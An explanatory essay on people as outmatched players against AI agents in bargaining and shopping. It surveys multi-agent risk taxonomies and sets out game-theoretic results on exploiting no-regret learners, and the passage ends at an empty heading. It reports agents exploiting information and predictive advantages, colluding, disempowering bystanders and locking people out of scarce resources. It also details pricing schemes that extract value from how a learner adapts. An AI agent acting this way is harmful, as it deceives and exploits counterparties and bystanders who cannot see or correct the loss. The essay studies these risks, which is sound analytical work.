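# Humans as the weakest players among interacting AI agents

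## What it means for a person to be the weakest player

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It might compare products, bargain over a price, place trades or handle a complaint. Companies and individuals now run many such agents, so agents increasingly deal with one another and with people they don't work for. A person dealing with someone else's agent is often slower than the agent, remembers less, and is less able to predict what the other side will do next. Game theory, the study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, offers a way to study how much worse off this leaves the person.

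Shopping is an everyday case. In a Goldman Sachs survey cited in The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?*, about 58% of Americans said they would use AI tools for their 2026 holiday shopping. Walmart, the American retail chain, has an AI assistant called Sparky, which reached Canada on 30 October 2026, according to CityNews' *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (2026). Suppose a woman asks Sparky to find her a television for under $400. She types into a single chat box, but Walmart describes several agents working together behind it. NDTV Profit's *Walmart's AI Won't Let You Buy That Extra Gallon of Milk* reports that the assistant can draw on a record of a shopper's recent purchases, online and in the store. Suppose also that rival chains use agents to read Walmart's prices every few minutes and adjust their own. The woman has fifteen minutes and a vague memory of what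 her last television cost.

### Principal, player and bystander

The woman has three different roles in this scene, and it is easy to run them together.

A principal is the person or body an agent acts for, which is the sense used in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A player is anyone whose choices affect the outcome of an interaction and who gains or loses by it. A bystander also gains or loses but cannot affect the outcome.

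A shopper might begin in Gemini, Google's assistant. While Gemini searches on her behalf, she is its principal. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* describes what happens if she picks a Walmart item there: Sparky, the store's own agent, takes over the basket, and she deals with it from then on. She is now a player, because she can buy, ask for something cheaper or leave, and each choice matters to the store as well as to her. Meanwhile, rival chains' agents are reacting to Walmart's prices. Tomorrow she will buy groceries from one of those chains at a price that came out of an exchange she never saw, in which she was a bystander.

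The usual vocabulary doesn't settle whether she is also Sparky's principal. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts as principals both the business that builds a product on the model and the member of the public who uses it. A retailer and its customer could therefore both be principals of the same assistant, even though one wants a higher price and the other a lower one. Sparky and Amazon's assistant also now carry advertisements, according to Digiday's *As AI shopping assistants multiply*, so advertisers have an interest too. If someone is plainly on the other side of a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards them but not to represent their interests.

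Lawyers have long dealt with this position. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agency law has rules for the principal, the agent and the third party who deals with the agent. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, third parties could not rely on agents.

Bystanders have less protection of this kind, because they have made no contract. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until colleagues struggle to arrange their own work, which can happen even if the assistant isn't trying to disadvantage anyone. To measure the effect, the researchers built small grid worlds with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that moves boxes around. They trained the assistant to increase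 the user's control over what happens next, then compared the bystander's control with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. The bystander had less control with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up. No real people took part and the simulated bystanders could not adapt, so this range does not estimate how often the effect occurs in actual offices.

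### Payoffs, outside options and rules

A shopper would pay up to $400 for a television that a store would sell for anything above $300. At a price of $350, she ends up $50 better off than if she had kept her money and gone without. That $50 is her payoff, a measure of how good an outcome is for a player. Her surplus is what she gains from the deal compared with having no deal, which is also $50 if her only alternative is to go without. The store gains $50 too, so there is $100 to divide, and the price determines how it is split.

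Her outside option is what she is left with if they don't reach an agreement. Going without a television is worth nothing to her, so with no other seller in reach she would pay $399 rather than walk away. If a shop across the road sells the same set for $370, walking away is worth $30. Her payoff at $350 is still $50, but her surplus from this deal is only $20, and she will refuse any price above $370.

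The rules of the encounter matter as much as these numbers. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' choices or reports into an outcome. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a public explanation of the work behind the 2007 economics prize, gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each names a price without seeing the other's, and if his is higher than hers, Peter buys the piano at the midpoint of the two prices. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1,000.

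If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would go through. But Erika does better by asking for somewhat more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by offering somewhat less. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which each player's choice is the best available given the others' choices. In the best equilibrium, a sale happens only if the piano is worth at least $250 more to Peter than to Erika. So if it is worth $500 to her and $700 to him, she asks for about $583, he offers $550, and there is no sale.

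A sale at $600 would have left each of them $100 better off, so the failed sale lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Hammond and colleagues list conflict among the failures in their catalogue of risks and define it as an outcome off this frontier when the parties' interests partly overlap.

An outcome on the frontier can still be poor for the weaker side. If Peter honestly bids $700 and Erika uses a program that has predicted his bid, the program asks for $699 and the piano sells for $699.50. Peter gets 50 cents of the $200 that the sale creates. This outcome is on the frontier because any better price for Peter is worse for Erika. Peter is an outmatched player here, meaning that others can predict, outpace or out-plan him and he cannot do the same to them.

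### What a player can be weaker at

Capability asymmetry is a lasting gap between players in speed, memory, information, prediction of others, planning depth, the number of copies a player can field, or the cost of each interaction. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the phrase for a world in which AI as a whole is far more capable than humanity as a whole. In a shop, the gaps are smaller and easier to tell apart.

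A person's disadvantages in speed and memory are straightforward. Anadolu's *How leading retailers worldwide are putting AI to work* reports that Amazon's assistant can track a price and buy automatically once it falls to a level the customer has set. A person who checks the price once a day will probably miss a discount that lasts ten minutes. A person also has less information, which is a separate disadvantage from memory, because the store has records of its own costs and stock levels while the shopper sees only the price.

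Game theory differs from the theory of gambling in what a player has to predict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player facing other reasoning agents has to work out how they will reason and cannot treat their moves as acts of nature. A store may have records of thousands of similar conversations to help it predict what a shopper will do, while the shopper has perhaps ten minutes' experience of the store's agent. Planning depth is the number of moves ahead a player can consider. For example, a store may lose money on a printer because it expects to sell the ink.

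Copies and cost are less familiar because human opponents seldom differ much in either. Software is easy to duplicate, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the expense of training one system over millions of instances. A store can therefore hold ten thousand conversations at once and try a different opening price in each. However, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benefit of adding agents can fall sharply when the agents are much alike. Another round of haggling costs the store a fraction of a cent in computing but takes up part of the shopper's evening. With $10 at stake, it would make sense for her to give in first even if she were the better haggler.

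A person can trail an agent in one of these ways but not in another. Sharp and colleagues note that agents themselves can vary separately in intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and temperament. An aggressive disposition may help an agent negotiate but make it unsuitable for customer service. The same applies to a person facing an agent, so "least capable" means little without a specified task. The shopper is slower than the store's agent at nearly everything, yet she knows how much she would really pay, which is the figure the agent most needs. Peter's 50 cents depended on the program having guessed how much he would pay.

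In Advanced Chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, the weaker chess player could be better at directing the programs. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) cites Garry Kasparov's account, in which players who directed several programs well could make up for being weaker at chess. Whether the human still has a task like this depends on the case and can change as the machines improve.

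A capability gap does not by itself make people worse off. In Mohseni's model, even if the AI cares nothing for people, there may be a division of resources that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. Whether there is one depends on how much the AI depends on what humans supply and how large a share people need to be as well off as before, not on how much the AI can produce from a given amount of resources. Greater capability hurts people indirectly in this model, for example by making the AI less dependent on them.

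### Worse off than what?

Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, said on an earnings call covered by NDTV Profit that customers who use Sparky spend 40% more per order than those who don't. That doesn't show that Sparky harmed them. Someone planning a week of meals may be more likely both to use the assistant and to place a large order. Even if Sparky did cause the extra spending, the customers may be glad of what they bought. To call the result a harm, one has to say what it is worse than, and there are at least three possible baselines.

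The most obvious comparison is with what the person had before. Suppose the store sold the $400 television from the earlier example to everyone for $370 last year. This year its agent quotes each shopper a separate price, and the woman pays $390. (The store in this example has made no promises about pricing. CityNews reports that Furner has promised Walmart's assistant will not use income or shopping history to set personalised prices.) She accepts because she is $10 better off than if she left without the television, but she is $20 worse off than she would have been last year, and refusing will not bring the old price back.

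Mohseni argues that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed, which for the weaker side can be less than it had before the two met. An agreement can therefore be peaceful and acceptable to everyone and still leave the weaker side worse off than if it had never met the stronger one.

Philosophers have a related dispute about what counts as harm. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states the counterfactual view that an event harms someone overall if and only if that person would have been better off had it not happened. On this view, whether the shopper was harmed depends on which event is assessed. The purchase did not harm her, since without it she would have had no television, but the store's switch to individual quotes did, provided the old price would otherwise have stayed. A rival view compares people with how they were beforehand, and *A Hybrid Account of Harm*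 (Unruh, 2022) defends it against counterexamples that many had thought fatal. The two views disagree if, for example, the price was going to rise to $395 anyway, because $390 is then worse for her than last year's price but better than the price she would otherwise have faced.

A second baseline is what a player as capable as the opponent would have got in the same position. Two bargainers of equal skill, with equally poor alternatives, might settle on the television at around $350. If the shopper pays $360, she does $10 better than last year but $10 worse than a bargainer as skilled as her opponent would have, so whether she counts as worse off depends on the baseline. This second comparison isolates the effect of capability. An experimenter can test it by having first a person and then an AI agent play the same opponent from the same position, and comparing their payoffs.

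The loss from being the less strategic player has to be measured as an average, because no single sale would reveal it. If Peter had bid his honest $700 against Erika's $583, he would have bought the piano for about $642 and gained $58. The shrewder Peter bid $550 and got nothing, so judged by that sale alone, shrewdness was a mistake. But over all the sellers he might have met, the honest bid earns him an average of about $76 and the shrewd one about $101. The $25 difference is what he loses by being less strategic.

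The closest philosophical idea to this baseline is Alan Wertheimer's fair price, which is what a thing would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market without information gaps or undue pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes the idea and raises some problems for it. Information takes effort to acquire, and professors legitimately earn a living from knowing things that their students don't. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich without being wronged. So a person can get a worse price than Wertheimer's and still have no grievance.

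The third baseline is a fair share, but there is no agreement on what that is. An equal split of the surplus can give implausible results. If a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9% of the surplus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by the equal-split test, she is exploiting the seller.

A deal can also be unfair when the bargainers are equally skilled. Suppose thieves take everything from a traveller's hotel room except her phone. With time she might sell it for as much as $1,000, but she needs money today and would accept $100. She can find only one buyer, who will pay at most $200. If the two are equally skilled, they would probably agree on $150. She has lost nothing through lack of skill, but the price still looks unfair because an injustice put her in that position. A more skilled negotiating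 agent might have got her $190, but not the $1,000 she might have had without the burglary.

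## Where accounts of multi-agent AI risk place people

Since at least 2018, researchers have been listing what could go wrong when AI agents interact. People appear in these lists mostly as the owners of agents, as supervisors, or as the public that suffers when a system fails. The lists less often include someone in the television shopper's position, who has to make a choice when dealing with another party's agent and could lose money. The role a person is given determines which of their losses count as failures.

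### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents' goals are identical, partly overlapping or opposed, and by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable. Several later frameworks cite or borrow from their catalogue.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, a language model trained on American driving rules (pull right for an ambulance) shared a road with one trained on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals only partly overlap, as in wars, lawsuits, and overfishing. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high at the buyers' expense.

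Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something relevant that another does not;
- network effects, where a small change or error spreads through many connected agents;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours traits such as aggression or deceit;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents react to one another in a loop, as trading programs did in the American "flash crash" of 2010;
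- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or can make threats that nobody is able to call off;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has;
- multi-agent security, which includes attacks that copy themselves from one agent to the next.

In accounts of multi-agent AI risk, people are usually principals. They also appear as targets of deception and blackmail, customers of colluding firms, and overseers who can halt a system.

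The catalogue largely leaves out a shopper haggling with one store's agent, because it excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. That limit is sensible for a report on multi-agent risks, but research on single systems tends to miss her too. Hammond and colleagues observe that most AI safety work considers one system, often with one implied human, and that human is normally the person the system is meant to serve.

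### An efficient deal is not a conflict

Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as a conflict only if it lies off the Pareto frontier. In the piano sale, Erika's program predicted Peter's bid and he gained only 50 cents of the $200 at stake, but the outcome was on the frontier, so it was not a conflict. It was not miscoordination either, because the two wanted different things, and it was not collusion, because nobody had teamed up against anybody.

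If Peter and Erika are equally shrewd, some worthwhile sales fail. Averaged over all the values they might place on the piano, and counting a failed sale as zero, they together gain about $141 per meeting, or $70 each. If Peter instead always bids honestly and Erika's program always predicts his bid, every worthwhile sale goes through and the total gain rises to about $167. This counts as an improvement under the definition of conflict, even though Peter's average gain falls from $70 to less than 50 cents.

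The catalogue's discussion of bargaining also concerns waste, meaning good deals that fail because neither side knows the other's limits. Hammond and colleagues mention formal principles for choosing among possible agreements, starting with John Nash's from 1950, as a way for the parties to avoid making incompatible demands. They don't use these principles to judge whether a completed deal was bad.

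They also set aside situations where cooperation is desirable but the parties' interests are completely opposed, since one party can then gain only what another loses. In a piano sale, both sides prefer a sale to no sale, but their interests are completely opposed when they choose between acceptable prices.

The paper has a good reason to stop at the frontier, since everyone can agree that an outcome is bad if all of them could have done better, but not on what a fair split would be. Its ethics section does warn that more powerful or more numerous agents might out-negotiate and exploit weaker ones, leading to a world in which "might makes right", and extends the worry to people who have no agent (the subject of a later section). Its safety section adds that agents able to exploit others could bring their deployers huge advantages. But exploitation is not one of the three failure modes, so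 a tester who looked only for miscoordination, conflict and collusion would find nothing wrong with Erika's program.

### Victims, creators and users

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well harms its own outcome because of what others did. Several of his five types of failure involve an opponent exploiting a victim, for example by feeding it false information. He makes no assumption about how either one learns or optimises, so the victim could be a person.

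His main example is poker. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals before anyone bets, and even a simplified version with betting has roughly a billion billion situations. Players must also infer what they can from each bet while allowing for bets meant to mislead. No human or machine can represent all these possibilities, so every player relies on a simplified model of their opponents. An opponent can exploit whatever that model leaves out.

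In this scheme, though, the victim has to go wrong in one of two ways. Either its target stops matching what it really wants, or something it has learned about cause and effect stops being true. A shopper who treats a "reduced" sticker as proof of a bargain fits the scheme. It leaves out the woman who paid $390 for the television because her only alternative was to go without, since she chose correctly and still did worse than the year before.

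In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify harms to society by who is accountable for the AI. They ask whether one group is responsible, whether it expected a large effect, whether it foresaw or intended harm, and whether it is a state. People appear either as the AI's creators or as the society that is harmed. A retailer that knowingly let its agent exploit millions of shoppers would probably fall under "willful indifference", which covers harm that creators permit as a side effect of a goal such as profit. A regulator could use this classification to decide whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't explain how the shoppers lost.

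One of their fictional stories comes closer to showing people as weak players. Employers start using an algorithm that predicts whether a job applicant will be arrested. Rejected applicants struggle to find work, some turn to theft, and the arrests feed back into the algorithm. The applicants' choices affect the outcome, but they can do little about the algorithm's predictions of them. In the other main story, automated companies gradually come to trade mainly with one another. That story treats humanity as one large group that can't agree when to intervene, so no particular person deals directly with a company's agent.

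Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, which make four parties with the assistant itself. Hammond and colleagues summarise the aim as building systems that don't unjustifiably favour one party over the others. By this standard, Peter can object that Erika's program favoured her almost completely, whereas the Pareto test gives him no grounds for complaint. However, he is neither the program's user nor its developer, so he has to make his claim as a member of society. His complaint also depends on what counts as "unjustifiably", because an agent employed to bargain for someone is supposed to favour that person to some extent.

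### A definition that misses the best exploiters

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes exploitation among the 15 risks it tests in simulations. An agent exploits an information asymmetry if using its private information raises its own payoff but lowers collective welfare. Formally, U(π) > U(π′) while W(π) < W(π′), where U is the agent's payoff, W is collective welfare, π is the way the agents behave when one of them uses its private information, and π′ is the way they would behave if it had no such advantage.

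Whether a lopsided deal counts as exploitation depends on W, which the definition leaves open. Suppose W is the total gain. A supplier can make a product for 40, a purchaser would pay up to 120, and without any informational advantage they split the gain of 80 evenly. Then the supplier learns something about the purchaser and holds out for 90% of the gain, which loses it three deals in ten. Its average payoff rises from 40 to about 50 and the average total falls from 80 to 56, so this is exploitation. A supplier with better information might take 90% without losing any deals. It would earn 72 and the total would stay at 80, so the definition would not count this more skilful supplier as exploiting the purchaser.

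This was probably not the intention. The sentence introducing the definition refers to "fair or efficient" outcomes, and with a version of W that penalised inequality, the definition would cover both suppliers. The experiment also uses a different measure, the supplier's share of the gain, which is (p − c)/(m − c) for a price p, a cost c and a purchaser's ceiling m. It does not use the Pareto frontier.

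In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an AI supplier and an AI purchaser bargained for up to ten rounds. The supplier received either no extra information, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or all of this plus the purchaser's maximum price. The supplier's share peaked at 56% in one set of negotiations and 68% in the other, both times when it knew the maximum price. With a cost of 40 and a maximum price of 120, a 56% share means a price of about 85, modestly above the 80 of an even split. In one of the two sets, the agents almost never reached agreement when the supplier knew about the hurry but not the maximum price. Each condition had only three runs and no purchaser was human, so the results are weak evidence of how a person would fare.

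### Frameworks from 2026

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents. It lists "information and capability asymmetries" among its risk factors and notes that the information gap can widen over repeated dealings. A stronger agent is better placed to find a flaw in its counterparty and build a strategy around it. The framework also says that collusion usually benefits the organisation running the agent, while consumers bear the cost.

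Reid and colleagues focus primarily on agents dealing with other agents, which leaves out the people in some of their own examples. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with freight carriers by phone and email. Reid and colleagues present both as previews of agents bargaining with agents, but they add that the suppliers are currently human and the carriers largely so.

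Other recent work gives people different roles. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose rules and sanctions that would give agents an incentive to behave as their human designers want. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people coordinate and check the work of a growing number of agents. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) criticises recent taxonomies, including that of Hammond and colleagues, for tending to treat agents as purely technical systems. Its taxonomy of workplace risks is based on 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from a test of live agents. The second-largest category, at 21.3%, is the erosion of capabilities such as workers' skills and their ability to oversee AI, a serious harm that people suffer as colleagues and supervisors of AI.

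The narrower view also appears in surveys and tests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines multi-agent risks in terms of conflict, collusion and the structure of multi-agent systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses the category for hazards that emerge from interactions between agents.

Some accounts are exceptions and do treat people as weaker players. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes a person talking to an agent that represents a third party. The agent may know the person's interests and political views, but the person cannot read the agent. The person is in effect an outmatched player, although the paper deals only with persuasion. Mohseni models humanity as a weaker bargainer that loses more from conflict as AI becomes more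 capable, while the damage it can do in return becomes a smaller fraction of what the AI produces. But his human player is the whole species, which, unlike an individual, can't take its business to a competitor.

### What the principal's view misses

When the person is a player, the simplest harm is a lopsided deal like Peter's. Such a deal can be efficient, and the stronger party's agent may have followed its instructions perfectly.

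Peter might also never find out. He paid $699.50, and he would have seen the same price whether Erika valued the piano at $690 or at $100. Huang and colleagues needed both the supplier's cost and the purchaser's ceiling to work out the supplier's share, but a real buyer knows only the ceiling. People don't report losses they can't see, so databases of AI incidents are likely to miss them.

Another harm comes from being predictable. Manheim gives the example of the energy company Enron. Electricity grids set prices with programs that follow known criteria, so an owner of power plants could move prices in its own favour by choosing when to shut them for maintenance. Similarly, an agent that meets a shopper often enough can learn that she always gives in at the third offer, and plan around it. Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of learning as something one agent does to another.

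AI agents can also shut people out. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and lets its user choose later. They class this as a conflict, and the empty tables are a waste. But if assistants released unwanted tables at once and other assistants took them within a second, no tables would be empty, and someone booking by telephone still couldn't get one.

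### Is this just consumer protection or misalignment?

A sceptic could say that existing concepts already cover all of this. Shops have always known more than their customers, which is why consumer protection exists. On this view, calling the customer an outmatched player adds very little when a store's agent lies about stock or rival sellers fix their prices.

The objection is weaker where nobody has broken a rule. Erika's program told no lies, and Peter agreed to the price. Manheim notes that Enron's use of maintenance schedules to manipulate prices was legal. Lawmakers could extend the rules, but they would first need a way to tell which legal deals do damage. Also, many of the people affected are not consumers. Walmart's suppliers and the freight carriers are businesses, and in the study by Yang and colleagues, the office workers who couldn't get a meeting room weren't buying anything.

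Whether the problem is misalignment depends on the definition. Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal. Erika's program does so, and improving its alignment in this sense could only make things worse for Peter. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some writers use a wider sense, in which the system's actions must also be good. The program may well be misaligned in that sense, and it may also be misaligned under Gabriel and colleagues' account. But we could call it misaligned and still not know how much of the $200 Peter should have received, or how anyone would detect the problem from outside.

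The sceptic is right that a person can lose badly to an AI agent for old reasons, such as having only one seller within reach. Replaying the encounter with the person replaced by an AI agent as capable as the other one, as suggested earlier, would show whether such reasons explain the loss. If the replacement does no better, the problem is the person's position in the market, and the existing law and economics of market power are the right tools. If it does better, the difference is what the person lost by being the weaker player, and that loss could grow as agents improve even if nothing else about the market changes.

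## How a stronger player exploits the way a weaker one learns

A shopper who deals with the same store every week learns to return to offers that have served her well and drop those that haven't. If the store's agent can predict how she adjusts, it can choose this week's offers partly for their effect on what she buys next month. Most of the theory concerns learning algorithms, such as programs that bid for advertising space, and it shows exactly how much a learner can lose. The evidence on people comes from simple games played for small sums, and it only partly fits the theory.

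### Learning without regret

Suppose a player faces the same choice many times. Her regret is the most she could have earned by choosing the same action every time, minus what she did earn. If action i would have earned her r(i, t) in round t, and she chose action a(t), her regret over T rounds is the maximum of Σ r(i, t) over all actions i, minus Σ r(a(t), t).

A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Several standard algorithms achieve this without knowing anything about the opponent. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that most advertisers bidding on Bing behave consistently with no-regret learning.

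Many of these algorithms are also mean-based, meaning that they nearly always pick the action with the best record so far. More exactly, whenever one action's total falls more than γT behind another's, the learner picks the trailing action with probability at most γ, where γ is a small number that shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights, a well-known example, picks each action with probability proportional to exp(ηR), where R is the action's total so far and η, the learning rate, sets how strongly the learner reacts to that total.

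Regret compares the learner's earnings with what another action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. The weakness of this measure is that an opponent who was watching might have responded to the other action with different moves.

### From free coffee to overpriced coffee

Suppose an agent sets the prices of an office coffee machine. Half of the customers value a coffee at 50 cents and half at $1, and the agent can't tell them apart. With a fixed price, it can earn at most 50 cents per visit on average, either by charging 50 cents and selling to everyone or by charging $1 and selling to half.

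Now suppose the machine has a single button marked "up to $1". Customers can press it or walk past, and they find out the actual price only after pressing it. Each customer visits 1,000 times. Coffee is free for the first 500 visits and costs $1 for the last 500.

By visit 500, a customer who values coffee at 50 cents has gained $250 from pressing the button. She loses 50 cents on every later coffee, but a mean-based learner goes by the total, which stays above zero until visit 1,000. So she keeps paying $1 for a coffee worth half that to her, and ends with no net gain. Walking past every time would also have gained her nothing, so she has no regret by the definition above.

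The seller hasn't gained yet either. Each customer has paid $500 over 1,000 visits, still an average of 50 cents. The $1 customers have had 500 free coffees worth $1 each, and the seller can never recover that value with a price capped at $1.

The full scheme of Braverman and colleagues avoids this by using several buttons with short, staggered free periods. Say button A is free for 100 visits and costs $1 from then on. A 50-cent customer's record with A climbs to $50 and is back at zero by visit 200. Button B, which has given nothing so far, is then free for 80 visits before it too costs $1. Her record with B climbs to $40 and is back at zero by visit 360, when button C begins a free period of 64 visits. She moves from button to button, paying nothing for half of her coffees and $1 for the rest.

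The $1 customer keeps paying $1 at A even while B's coffee is free. Her record with A reaches $100 and stays there, because she then pays exactly what each coffee is worth to her. B's free period can raise B's record only to $80, so A's record remains higher.

With ten buttons, the $1 customer pays $900 over the 1,000 visits and the 50-cent customer about $446.

| Pricing | Seller's average per visit | Customers' average gain per visit |
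|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 50 cents | 50 cents | 25 cents |
| Fixed price of $1 | 50 cents | 0 |
| One button, free and then $1 | 50 cents | 25 cents |
| Ten staggered buttons | 67 cents | 5 cents |
| Many buttons, very short free periods | nearly 75 cents | almost 0 |

Customers value a coffee at 75 cents on average, so a seller who reaches that ceiling has taken essentially all of the value. The seller doesn't need to know the individual values, because one version of the scheme works for any mix of them.

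Braverman and colleagues call the auction unnatural, and it depends on customers learning the price only after they have chosen. A person who sees "$1" on the display can refuse a coffee that is worth 50 cents to her. Free trials that turn into paid subscriptions and fees that show up on a later bill are closer to the model. Even then, staying for a while can be reasonable because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, a buyer who doesn't know the seller's plan can't tell whether a run of high prices is the new normal or an exception.

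One defence is never to bid more than the item is worth. In the coffee example, this limits the seller to 50 cents, provided a higher bid never lowers the chance of getting the coffee. This defence helps less when values vary more. Suppose half of the customers value a coffee at 25 cents, a quarter at 50 cents and a quarter at $1. The best fixed price earns 25 cents per visit, while capturing the full value of every coffee would earn 50. A seller who starts with a high minimum price and lowers it later can still earn about 29 cents from customers who never overbid.

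The other defence is a better learning rule. If the $1 customer had copied the 50-cent customer's behaviour, she would have got 893 coffees for $446 and gained $447 instead of $100. Braverman and colleagues build this comparison into an algorithm for a buyer whose values change from day to day. On a day when she wants the item badly, the algorithm also considers acting as it would on a day when she wanted it less. Against such a buyer, no scheme earns the seller appreciably more per round than the best fixed price.

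### Limits on what the stronger player can take

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question from selling to two-player games in general. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other side choose its best reply. For the coffee seller, this is 50 cents, earned by announcing a fixed price and keeping to it. Under a mild condition, a stronger player can get very close to this value against any no-regret learner.

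The stronger player can get more than that only if the learner has a further weakness. Deng and colleagues show this weakness in a game where the learner can play Left, Middle or Right and the stronger player can play Top or Bottom. The stronger player, whose Stackelberg value is zero, plays Top for the first half of the game. During that half, Left earns the learner a tiny amount per round, Right earns nothing and Middle loses 1. The stronger player then switches to Bottom, after which Left loses 1 per round, Right still earns nothing and Middle gains 1.

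A mean-based learner soon gives up on Left. Middle is now its best action, but Middle's record is so bad that it doesn't recover until the very end. The learner therefore plays Right, which gives the stronger player 2 per round against Bottom. Over the whole game the stronger player averages 1 per round. In the coffee example, the misleading record was a good one, which made a bad purchase look attractive.

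The learner in this game has no regret, because none of the three actions, played throughout, would have earned noticeably more than zero, but it does have swap regret. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, in all the rounds where it played that action, with whichever action would have done best in those rounds. Replacing every Right with Middle would have earned the learner 1 more per round for half of the game. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can take appreciably more than the Stackelberg value from a no-swap-regret learner, meaning one whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero.

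They prove the same limit for any no-regret learner with only two actions, because avoiding ordinary regret is then enough to avoid swap regret. The limit also holds in constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, so whatever the stronger player gains shows up as the learner's regret.

This does little to protect ordinary buying and selling, which isn't constant-sum because only a completed sale creates a surplus. The two-action limit also assumes that the learner's payoffs don't depend on a private value that changes from round to round. In the example with values of 25 cents, 50 cents and $1, the seller earns 33 cents per visit from a single button that is free for the first half of the visits and then costs $1, even though customers can only press it or walk past.

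### The cost of computing a strategy, and what remains in zero-sum games

Finding the best way to exploit a learner can be very hard. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal strategy in every game against a learner that uses multiplicative weights, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP). For any efficient algorithm, there are games in which its strategy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every distance is 1 or 2, into a repeated game, so an efficient algorithm for exploiting the learner could also be used to find short routes efficiently.

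This concerns the worst case, in games where the number of actions grows with the length of play. Assos and colleagues list cases for which other researchers have found efficient methods, including auctions, contracts, games with two actions per player, and learners with a small memory. The last case is discouraging for people, whose memory is limited. A seller can also gain an advantage without using the best possible strategy.

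Two papers from 2026 examine how much a stronger player can gain in zero-sum games, the constant-sum games in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. In these games, the limit rules out a lasting gain per round but allows a total gain that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows two ways a stronger player who knows the learner's rule can extract such a gain from a broad family of no-regret algorithms.

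The first method is to play a safe fixed strategy and profit while the learner is still trying out inferior actions. This earns an amount proportional to N/η, where N is the number of inferior actions and η is again the learning rate. The second is to alternate between strategies so that the learner keeps adjusting to the previous one. In random games this very probably earns at least a fixed multiple of ηT. A higher learning rate therefore reduces the learner's loss to the first method but increases its loss to the second. The best compromise leaves a loss proportional to √T. If the loss were exactly √T, it would be 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 0.001 per round after a million.

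*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same researchers, illustrates the second method with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper who leans towards whichever side has worked in the past can be led back and forth by a kicker who knows this. The paper also shows that the goalkeeper is generally no safer if his information about past kicks is unreliable. Under common kinds of random error, the kicker can still gain in proportion to √T if the goalkeeper's average response leaves something to exploit. But the kicker has to know the goalkeeper's learning rule and average response, and nobody knows a person's learning rule that precisely, so the kicker would have to estimate it.

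### An adversary trained on human choices

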